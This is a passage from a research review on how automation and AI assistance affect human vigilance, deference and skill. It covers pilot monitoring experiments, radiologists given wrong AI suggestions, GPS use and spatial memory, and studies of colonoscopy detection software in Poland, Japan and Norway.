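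Older laboratory experiments show the same influence of reliability and workload. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated monitor watched for faults, some of which it missed. After about 20 minutes, people whose monitor's reliability stayed constant were much worse at catching its failures than people whose monitor's reliability alternated between high and low. When watching the monitor was their only task, people caught its failures efficiently at any level of reliability, so complacency in this experiment depended on having other work to do.

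Inattention also makes it harder to take over when automation fails. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied people who made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend an action. People were less aware of their situation when they used automation, and those with low awareness took longer to decide once the system failed. They lost less awareness when they kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information.

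### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A skilled and attentive doctor can still defer to a system that is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, in an experiment that Sánchez describes in detail. The radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale, after being given suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

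| Readers' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but it helped somewhat when the suggestion was wrong. The most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, their overall accuracy comes to about 0.7 × 82.3 + 0.3 × 45.5 = 71%, while a person with no medical training who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%.

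Lost skill cannot explain the effect, since radiologists don't lose their skill over 50 mammograms. Deference can therefore appear as soon as people start using a system, long before their skills decline. However, the experiment doesn't show how often deference causes errors in real screening. Systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than the advice in the experiment, and the radiologists knew that their mistakes would not harm patients. The experiment also compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may reflect the help that right suggestions gave.

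An eye-tracking study covered by the same review does compare readers with and without AI. Ten readers from Britain's national breast-screening service examined 60 cases both ways. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they used the AI. The readers clearly had the skill to find many of these cancers but failed to use it when the AI marked nothing, as with the missing box in colonoscopy. Their eye movements also changed when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that the AI affected where they looked as well as what they concluded. The sample was small, though, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

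Teaching doctors about AI does not reliably stop them from deferring to it. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than the other half, whose advice was unaltered. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial did not test whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

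Doctors do not always defer to AI, and sometimes make the opposite mistake of failing to use good advice. In the randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4, an older language model. Those with access scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians with access scored lower than the model, but they may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

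### No comparison of clear and opaque systems

Each of these tests varied something that affects oversight, but none varied whether people could see the system's reasons.

| Test | Failure it measures | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | Lost skill | Hand-flying, navigation and diagnosis in the same pilots |
| Ebbatson | Lost skill | Pilots with more and less recent practice |
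| *Flying the Needles* | Lost skill | Short-haul and long-haul pilots |
| *Thoughts in Flight* | Wandering attention | Levels of automation, and flights going well or badly |
| *Vigilance impossible* | Wandering attention | Moments with and without competing tasks |
| Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh | Wandering attention | Constant and variable reliability |
| Endsley and Kiris | Wandering attention | Degrees of control over the decision |
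| Dratsch and colleagues | Deference | Right and wrong suggestions |
| Eye-tracking study | Deference, possibly with wandering attention | Reading with and without AI |
| AI-literacy trial | Deference | Unaltered advice and advice with planted errors |

Opacity is not an obvious cause of the pilots' lapses, which disuse, the automation's reliability and competing tasks can explain. The flight management computer follows a route that the pilots entered themselves and shows the plane's position on a map. Pilots can check its calculations with mental arithmetic. For example, a descent of 23,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute takes 11.5 minutes, and from this and the plane's speed they can work out roughly where to begin the descent. The monitoring pilots failed to call out altitude a quarter of the time, even though it is displayed in front of them.

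Opacity could still make things worse when the automation does something unexpected. Casner told Inside Science that the computer may have a plan that the pilot doesn't fully understand. *Thoughts in Flight* notes that some pilots understand or trust the automatic descent function more than others. The researchers did not compare the attention of pilots who understood the function well with that of pilots who didn't, which would have been a simple first check.

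In medicine, opacity is a more plausible cause, because a radiologist who receives only a rating cannot tell what it is based on. But another experiment in Sánchez's review suggests that deference has little to do with machines as such. Some physicians were told that a piece of wrong advice came from an AI, others that the same advice came from a human expert, and it harmed both groups' accuracy to a similar extent. The experiment by Khanna and colleagues still comes closest to testing opacity in medicine, and in it students deferred more to wrong diagnoses when the AI gave reasons. If practising doctors respond the same way, explaining a system's advice would make them defer more to its mistakes.

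## Studies of people who navigate with GPS

Drivers who use GPS are a good group in which to test whether following unexplained instructions weakens a skill. A navigation system tells a driver to turn left in 200 metres without giving a reason, much as an AI might give a diagnosis without an explanation. People have also followed such instructions for years, whereas most experiments on AI advice lasted minutes. *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?* cites an estimate that navigation apps had more than 300 million monthly users in China alone in early 2019.

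People who navigate with GPS could suffer two kinds of loss. A driver who follows instructions across an unfamiliar town may arrive without knowing the way back because she never learned the route, but she could still learn it by driving it again with the phone off. A driver who has lost the general ability to navigate would struggle to learn any new town. Only the loss of general ability is deskilling, while not knowing one town is closer to being out of the loop.

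### Heavier use and spatial memory

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, looked for a loss of general navigational ability. They tested 50 adults aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions, and used questionnaires to measure how often people relied on GPS and how dependent on it they felt. Participants then navigated two virtual mazes without help.

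In one maze, 12 paths led from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and other landmarks in the distance. Participants saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. They could remember where the path lay in relation to the landmarks, which takes spatial memory, or learn a fixed response, such as going left on seeing the pyramids. Following a turn instruction is similar to a fixed response. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that people who had learned only "go left" tended to choose the wrong path. In the other maze, participants collected objects from four of eight paths, then from the remaining four, and afterwards drew a map.

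People who had used GPS for more hours did slightly worse. Their lifetime hours of GPS use correlated at −0.22 with both their score on the first trial after the re-pairing and the quality of their maps, and at −0.26 with the number of landmarks they noticed. Hours of driving did not correlate with any of the results, so driving time doesn't explain the pattern.

Three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for a second test. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second re-paired trial (*r* = −0.68) and in map drawing (*r* = −0.52).

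Dahmani and Bohbot address the objection that poor navigators use GPS more. They argue that such people would know they had a poor sense of direction, so heavier users should rate theirs lower. In the full sample, these ratings were unrelated to lifetime hours of GPS use (*r* = 0.07) or to how often people relied on GPS (*r* = −0.01). People who felt dependent on GPS did rate themselves lower (*r* = −0.58), so the researchers adjusted for the ratings when they analysed dependence. Among the 13 participants who returned, heavier GPS use was not associated with a significant fall in self-rating either.

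But 13 people are too few to support this argument. The correlation between their GPS use and the change in their self-ratings was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to 0.98. That interval is compatible with almost any relationship, including the one the researchers wanted to rule out. The self-ratings were also a poor guide to ability. People who rated their sense of direction highly did somewhat worse on the re-paired trials, so a person's navigation could well deteriorate without their self-rating falling.

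The decline itself is also uncertain. Dahmani and Bohbot used a resampling method and found seven of 22 correlations significant in the returning group. A conventional two-sided test with the same adjustments would require a correlation of about 0.6 in a sample this small, and only four of the seven reach it. Four is still more than chance would normally produce, but many of the measures overlap. The researchers warn against strong conclusions, although they consider a causal effect likely. Their follow-up is a good reason to run a larger study, which they did not plan for when they recruited the original 50 participants.

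### What the pooled studies measured

In 2024, Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled 81 results from 18 of them.

| Outcome | Pooled correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment, such as drawing a map of it or pointing to places in it | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
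| Wayfinding, such as reaching a destination or retracing a route | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The two negative correlations are small. A correlation of −0.18 means GPS use accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's knowledge of an environment. The result for self-ratings may arise because people who think they have a poor sense of direction turn to GPS for reassurance.

The apparently favorable wayfinding result for GPS users is weak evidence of how well they navigate unaided, because the GPS group used the device during testing in eight of the review's nine wayfinding experiments. This is like judging an endoscopist's unaided skill with the detection software on. Miola and colleagues acknowledge the lack of evidence on wayfinding without GPS.

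The result for environmental knowledge mixes the two kinds of loss. In six experiments, people who had explored a place with GPS were then tested on it. They did worse than the comparison group in two experiments, better in two and about the same in two, but in one of the experiments where they did better, they could still use the device during the test. The other five studies correlated people's GPS use with their performance, and heavier users did worse in all five. Such correlations cannot show which came first. Miola and colleagues suspect that weaker navigators use GPS more and become weaker still as a result. They also judged 16 of the 23 studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

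### Has the general ability declined?

Studies that directly measure navigation disagree about whether heavy GPS users are worse at it. In *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024), 61 people learned the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus, then pointed to them and placed them on a map. Those who depended more on GPS did worse (*r* = −0.34). The correlation with using turn-by-turn directions was weaker and not significant (*r* = −0.23). If unexplained commands caused the poor navigation, turn-by-turn use should predict it at least as well as general dependence does, but the sample is too small to show whether the two correlations differ.

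By contrast, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, found no association between reliance on GPS and navigation performance. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* likewise found that heavier GPS users rated their sense of direction lower but did not navigate measurably worse. The paper suggests that older drivers may have formed their spatial abilities before GPS became common. If so, their results are weak evidence about people who have had GPS since they first learned to drive, who risk never developing those abilities (never-skilling).

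Drivers may also get more practice at navigating than their total hours of GPS use suggest. Topete and colleagues combined the questionnaires from their laboratory study with those of 188 people online, and found that people used turn-by-turn directions less in places they knew better, whether their sense of direction was good or poor. Since even occasional practice seems to slow the loss of a skill, a driver who uses GPS only in unfamiliar towns might keep her ability to navigate.

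An experiment that assigns people to use GPS for a long time would avoid the problem of self-selection. Miola and colleagues describe one by Iveta Fajnerová and colleagues (2018), in which participants wore augmented-reality glasses with GPS for about three hours a week over three months. Their wayfinding did not change significantly. They used the glasses for about 40 hours in total, far less than many drivers use GPS, and Miola and colleagues rated the experiment as having a high risk of bias. It still tests deskilling more directly than a correlation between GPS habits and navigation scores does.

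### Arrows and position markers

Other researchers have changed what the display shows. Dey, Karahalios and Fu (2018), in *Getting There and Beyond*, gave 32 people a tablet to guide them around one floor of an unfamiliar university building. Some saw a floor plan with an arrow that showed them when to turn. Others saw the same floor plan with their current position marked and had to work out the turns themselves. Two other groups saw live video from the tablet's camera, with either the arrow or a dial that pointed towards the destination. Only eight people used each display.

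People with the floor plan and arrow were faster on the first of four trips, averaging 4 minutes 15 seconds compared with 5 minutes 30 seconds for those with the marker. The difference was small on the other three trips. The marker group remembered their paths better, making 3.87 errors when they drew the turns and corridors, compared with 6.87 for the other group. Everyone later had to find three places without the tablet. The marker group did only slightly better, and the difference was not significant. Among people with video, however, those with the dial found 2.75 places and those with the arrow found 2.00.

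This experiment comes closest of the navigation experiments to varying the form of advice. The building, destinations and tracking method were the same, but one display gave people a decision while the other gave them information to make their own. The marker group's better memory also fits the nutrition experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, in which people learned more when given a reason without a recommendation.

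The people with arrows had no position marker, so they had less information as well as less to decide. The result therefore doesn't show that arrows themselves stop people learning. Dey, Fu and Karahalios (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of the Combination of Navigation Tools*, separated these two factors in a new experiment with 60 people, 15 to a display. One group had the floor plan and marker, and another had the same display with turn arrows added.

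| Experiment | What the floor plan showed | Errors in recalling the path | Error in pointing to places | Places found unaided, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Arrows only | 6.87 | 39° | 1.50 |
| 2018 | Position only | 3.87 | 32° | 1.87 |
| 2019 | Position only | 3.79 | 31° | 1.82 |
| 2019 | Position and arrows | 1.95 | 22° | 1.92 |

People with both cues were better at recalling the path and pointing than people with the marker alone, but no better at finding places unaided. Following a command therefore did not prevent learning when people could also see where they were. Adding the arrow to the dial on the video display brought no such benefit. Some people found the combination distracting, and 11 of the 15 settled on one cue and ignored the other.

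These experiments do not test opacity. The arrow comes without an explanation, but it simply points toward the destination, and anyone with a floor plan can check it. Even the people without a position marker could see the plan and the pins that marked their destinations. A radiologist who receives an unexplained cancer score has nothing comparable to consult. A turn instruction from a real navigation app falls in between, since a driver can look at the whole route but may not know why the app avoided the motorway.

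### Displays that keep people involved

In *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?* (2019), Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant asked 64 people to walk an 800-metre route through a residential part of Zurich. A tablet showed the route as a highlighted line on a map. Half of the walkers had to choose three landmarks along the way and type a short description of each. For the other half, the tablet vibrated and displayed descriptions of three landmarks the researchers had chosen. The researchers also varied whether the map showed the walker's position all the time or only for ten seconds at the press of a button.

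All four groups took about the same time, and nobody took a wrong turn. The researchers then asked the walkers to retrace the route from memory, imagining that they had lost their keys and that the battery was dead.

| Who chose the landmarks | Position on the map | Walkers who took a wrong turn on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| The walker | On request | 3 of 16 |
| The walker | Always | 3 of 16 |
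| The system | On request | 10 of 16 |
| The system | Always | 6 of 16 |

Choosing landmarks seems to have helped people remember the way without slowing them down. But being told to write down places "relevant" to the route may have made them suspect they would need to remember it, especially since all the walkers knew there would be a second task.

Making people press a button to see their position did not help. Those who had no landmarks to choose pressed it a median of 14 times, compared with three times for those who did, and they made the most errors. Brügger and colleagues suggest that the button drew their attention from the street to the tablet. Extra work therefore isn't useful in itself, and an AI system that made a doctor click to reveal each result might add work without any benefit.

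People may not need to make decisions to remember a route either. *Motoric Engagement, But Not Decision-making, During Encoding Influences Route Memory* (2024), a virtual-reality experiment, found that people remembered a route better if they controlled their own movement than if they travelled passively, even when a visual aid guided them. This fits Bainbridge's view that operators get to know a plant by acting on it. *This is not the way* (Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg, 2025) found that displaying cues to overall direction did not help people learn a large virtual environment.

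Spoken instructions that mention landmarks have had more success. Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017), in *Modified navigation instructions for spatial navigation assistance systems*, found that such instructions led people to learn about a virtual environment as they drove through it, without trying to. *Overcoming Spatial Deskilling Using Landmark-Based Navigation Assistance Systems* (2019) describes a series of follow-up experiments on how standard instructions impair learning and landmarks improve it. In *Electrocortical Evidence for Long-Term Incidental Spatial Learning Through Modified Navigation Instructions*, researchers added either another detail about the landmark or something personally relevant to the driver. They tested people's knowledge of the virtual city three weeks later and reported that the learning had lasted.

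A landmark instruction ties the turn to something the driver can see, such as a bookshop on the corner, but it is still a command and does not explain why the route turns there. These drivers learned more about the city but no more about why the system chose its routes.

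## Detection records from clinics before and after AI

Clinics record what doctors find in every colonoscopy, so researchers can check whether doctors' unaided work changes after a clinic introduces computer-aided detection (CADe). These doctors are experts doing their normal job over months or years, unlike the participants in most of the experiments. Unaided detection fell in the Polish study that Sánchez found, but not in studies from Japan and Norway.

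Doctors inspect the bowel wall mainly while slowly withdrawing the camera. During this stage, the software marks suspected growths with a box and sometimes a sound. If a growth seems real, the doctor removes it and sends it to a laboratory to establish whether it is an adenoma. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 26 to 27 false alarms per procedure, most of them brief.

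The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have a higher ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy, or to die of it. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) think this is probably because ADR reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

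CADe could weaken that link. In the 44 randomised trials summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), CADe raised ADR from 36.7% to 44.7%, but many of the extra adenomas are tiny. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covered about 17,600 routine procedures and found an ADR of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it. It found no difference for advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer. Nobody yet knows whether the extra detections prevent cancer. A fall in unaided ADR is easier to interpret, because it probably means doctors are inspecting the bowel less well.

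### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced CADe in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided procedures from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

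| Unaided procedures | Before CADe (795) | After CADe arrived (648) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.009 |
| Adenomas per procedure | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Advanced adenomas per procedure | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.92 |
| Procedures that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.35 |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell at all four centres and for most of the doctors. In a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Omer Ahmad called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

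The fall was uneven. The five female doctors' combined ADR dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. They did about a quarter of the procedures but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. The 14 male doctors' ADR went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The centres with the highest initial rates also saw the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it would explain the fall in the average only if the autumn of 2021 was an unusually good period overall.

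### The dispute over the Polish result

Zhou's main concern is that the patients differed between the two periods. Those in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62, and 45% were men compared with 38%. Budzyń and colleagues reply that men have more adenomas, so the higher share of men should have raised ADR. Younger patients have fewer adenomas, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the unadjusted odds ratio of 0.70, so these differences cannot explain the fall. Other differences between the patients might, since the records gave no reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases.

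A change in Polish health policy makes hidden differences between the periods before and after AI more likely. The national screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found fewer growths. This is possible, but the figures leave out the screening colonoscopies that the doctors no longer did, so their total workload may have risen much less. The change in the kind of patient is at least as serious a problem.

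Either problem should also have lowered detection on days when the software was on. ADR on those days was 25.3%, higher than on days without it but lower than the 28.4% before it arrived. The drop from 28.4% was not statistically significant, but CADe usually raises ADR in trials. Perhaps patients with fewer adenomas lowered the rate on all days, or perhaps the doctors' own detection had worsened and the software only partly made up for it. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, favours a version of the second explanation. He told The ASCO Post that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of CADe because using it had made doctors worse at the procedures they did without it.

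Zhou also points out that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. This is a serious gap because doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas, and withdrawal times would have shown directly whether these doctors had sped up.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find a real loss of skill hard to reconcile with the other measures, since neither adenomas per procedure nor advanced adenomas fell significantly. These results are weaker evidence against a loss of skill than they seem. Adenomas per procedure fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as ADR, and the drop missed statistical significance because the number varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas did not fall at all, but they are rare, and the data are compatible with a 20% drop in those too. They may also be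 easier to see, in which case a slightly less careful doctor would mainly miss small adenomas.

The short period is a harder objection to answer. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period to limit the influence of other changes over time, and argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much within it. But the same argument makes it less likely that the software eroded their skills so quickly.

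In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say it offers hypotheses, not definitive conclusions, and call for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### No decline over three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed computer-aided detection (CADe) in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers then matched patients with similar characteristics across the two groups, which left 2,356 in each. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part.

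The researchers tracked the doctors with a cumulative sum, a running score that makes gradual changes visible. In its simplest form, the score after *n* procedures is

*C*ₙ = (*x*₁ − *p*) + (*x*₂ − *p*) + … + (*x*ₙ − *p*)

where *x* is 1 if the doctor found an adenoma and 0 if not, and *p* is the expected detection rate. The score drifts upwards when a doctor finds adenomas more often than expected and downwards when detection gets worse.

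In rooms without CADe, doctors who had an ADR of at least 25% before its introduction kept improving, while those with a lower ADR showed no significant change.

This result counts against one explanation of the Polish fall, that doctors relax on unaided days because they use the software on others. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without the software, and for much longer. However, the Japanese study had no comparison group of doctors who never used CADe, so ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss. A dip in the first few months, followed by a recovery, might also be hard to see in a long-term trend. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the study as robust evidence against deskilling, but notes that the research team included developers of the CADe system. It also says that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced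 doctors, but all the doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced.

Henry and East draw a less reassuring conclusion from the Japanese data, suggesting that CADe may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found more high-grade adenomas and cancers in the rooms without CADe, and Henry and East describe the cancer rate there as more than twice as high. In a *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura gives the rates as 1.8% without CADe and 0.7% with it, and the numbers of cancers as 31 and 16. Since each group had 2,356 patients, those numbers amount to 1.3% and 0.7% of patients, so the published percentages are probably shares of the growths found. The numbers of high-grade adenomas were almost equal, at 79 without CADe and 72 with it.

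The difference in cancers remains, and chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Okumura replies that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, large enough for a doctor to see without help, so the patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. Either way, the possible harm here is distraction while the software is on, not loss of the ability to work without it.

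### Before, during and after CADe in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies done by thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics in three phases: before they had CADe, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven were less experienced, with between 100 and 1,000. Mori was also senior author on the Polish study.

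The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth that looked 5 millimetres or larger, and did not measure ADR. Norway's national registry uses the 5-millimetre measure because it doesn't depend on laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
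| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

CADe significantly raised detection among the less experienced doctors while they used it (adjusted odds ratio 1.43), but not among the experienced ones. After the doctors stopped using it, neither group's detection differed significantly from its level before CADe.

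The less experienced doctors seem to have kept more than half of their gain, mostly because the mix of doctors changed. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. All three had started with below-average rates, so their near absence raised the group's average. The other four hardly changed, going from 37.5% before CADe to 38.8% after it. The odds ratio is close to 1 because the statistical model adjusts for such differences between doctors.

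These doctors were also still learning. Their procedures after CADe came an average of 17 months later than those before it, and a doctor with a few hundred colonoscopies might well have improved over that time even without AI. That improvement could have hidden a small loss of skill or a slower rate of learning. The study also isn't a pure test of never-skilling, because every participant had learned the basics without CADe. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) came closer in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, which compared doctors who trained with CADe from the start with doctors who trained conventionally. The CADe-trained doctors did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors in total.

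Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to detect a rise of 5 percentage points, because they expected CADe to help. Its ability to detect a fall depends on the standard error of the difference between two rates:

SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the detection rates before and after, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of procedures. The experienced doctors did 1,075 procedures before and 1,045 after, which gives a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. If procedures are independent, the study had roughly a 90% chance of detecting a 6-point fall like the Polish one among these doctors, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 3-point fall. For the less experienced doctors, the chance of detecting a 6-point fall was about 60%. The result is therefore good evidence against a large lasting fall in detection among experienced doctors,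 but weak evidence against a small one.

The Norwegian and Polish results also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The odds ratios for experienced doctors were 0.93 in Norway and 0.69 in Poland, and the confidence intervals overlap. A rough test of the difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. The measures also differ, because the Polish figure includes adenomas of any size and the Norwegian one leaves out growths smaller than 5 millimetres. If doctors had become worse only at finding the smallest adenomas, the decline could have shown up in the Polish figure but not in the Norwegian one.

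### How the designs differ

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all highly experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Centres | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Procedures in the main analysis | 1,443, all unaided | 4,712, half of them unaided | 5,013, about two-thirds of them unaided |
| When doctors worked unaided | Before CADe, then on days when it was off | In rooms without CADe, over three years | Before CADe and after its removal |
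| Measure | ADR | Trend in ADR | Growths of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection | Fell by 6 points | Did not decline | No significant change |
| Main weakness | Patients and workload changed at the same time | Ordinary learning could hide a loss | Few doctors, and little chance of detecting a small fall |

None of the three had a group of similar doctors who worked without CADe throughout. Such a group would have shown how much detection changes between seasons for reasons unrelated to AI, and would have been especially useful in Poland.

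Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect could disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would reconcile the Polish results with those from Norway, but not with those from Japan, where doctors kept using it.

Doctors can also have CADe running without relying on it. The experienced Norwegians found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may have been ignoring it, and doctors who ignore an aid would probably not get worse when it is removed. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that most of those late in their careers had chosen to stop using CADe because its alerts distracted them, while those early in their careers often responded to every alert. In Poland, the software came on automatically on the assigned days. None of the studies measured how much each doctor relied on the software. Reliance might predict a later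 fall in detection better than the number of procedures done with CADe.

### Lost skill or less effort

If the fall in detection at the Polish clinics was real, lack of practice is unlikely to have caused it. The doctors did 648 unaided diagnostic procedures in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so they still had plenty of practice at searching without help. They probably lost some more practice when the screening programme stopped, but that had nothing to do with AI. Three months of slightly less practice should not noticeably weaken a skill built up over decades.

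A change in attention or effort would fit the speed of the fall better than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They told GI & Hepatology News that the fall pointed to a genuine change in behaviour. That would be disengagement, although their paper's title calls it deskilling. They did not measure motivation or focus, so their explanation is a guess.

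The best evidence that CADe changes how doctors search comes from an eye-tracking study by Joel Troya and colleagues (2022), in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when the software was on. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter about the Polish study, take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's markings and stop searching systematically. If that became a habit, it could continue when the software is off. But the eye-tracking study only compared viewing with and without the software, and did not test whether weeks of using it changed how doctors searched without it.

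In another letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a third possibility, skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the software to spot growths may pay less attention to each frame of the video and more to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or misleading. The idea is plausible, but if it is right, doctors should have improved at something else, and there is little sign of this in the Polish data. Even with the software on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it was introduced.

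Researchers could distinguish these explanations by recording unaided procedures and running the detection software on the videos afterwards. If the software marked an adenoma that the doctor had missed, the growth was in view and the doctor either didn't notice it or didn't recognise it. Eye-tracking could show whether the doctor looked straight at it, which would suggest a loss of skill, or never looked at it, which would suggest a lapse of attention. The videos would also show how quickly the doctor withdrew the camera and how much of the bowel wall never came into view.

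Another test would be to tell doctors, on some randomly chosen days without the software, that a colleague will review their videos. If detection returned to its old level on those days, the doctors still had the skill and had not been using it fully, since being watched cannot restore a lost ability.

Pedersen and colleagues could look for a similar pattern in data they already have. They treated all the procedures after CADe's removal as one phase. A lapse of attention should be greatest in each doctor's first few of those procedures and then fade, while a lost skill should take longer to return. The check would take little work, though with only 13 doctors it could detect only a large effect.

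### The box without a reason

The groups in Poland, Japan and Norway all used software that alerts doctors to a suspected growth without explaining why it looks suspicious. This opacity alone therefore cannot explain why detection fell only in Poland. None of the studies compared the software with a version that gives reasons, so they cannot show whether opacity contributed to the fall.

The boxes are also easy to check, since the doctor can wash the marked spot, view it from another angle and send a sample to the laboratory. If the colonoscopy results do reveal deskilling, then deskilling can happen even when the software's marks are easy to check.

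Budzyń and colleagues list explainable AI among the possible remedies, and van de Sande and colleagues want software to show the visual basis for its alerts. Explanations could help doctors dismiss false alarms. They could also protect unaided detection if they taught doctors what to look for, such as a subtle change in the pattern of blood vessels. But if doctors have stopped searching as carefully, better explanations of the software's alerts will not make them search areas it hasn't flagged.

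The Polish clinics would suit an experiment comparing software that only draws a box with software that also gives a short reason, because the days with the software off already provide a regular test of unaided detection.

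## Observation and interviews in workplaces

Clinic records show what doctors found, but not how they responded to the software's advice. Researchers can learn that only by watching people work or asking them about it. Both methods can reveal why someone accepts, checks or ignores a recommendation, though neither measures skill as well as a detection rate does.

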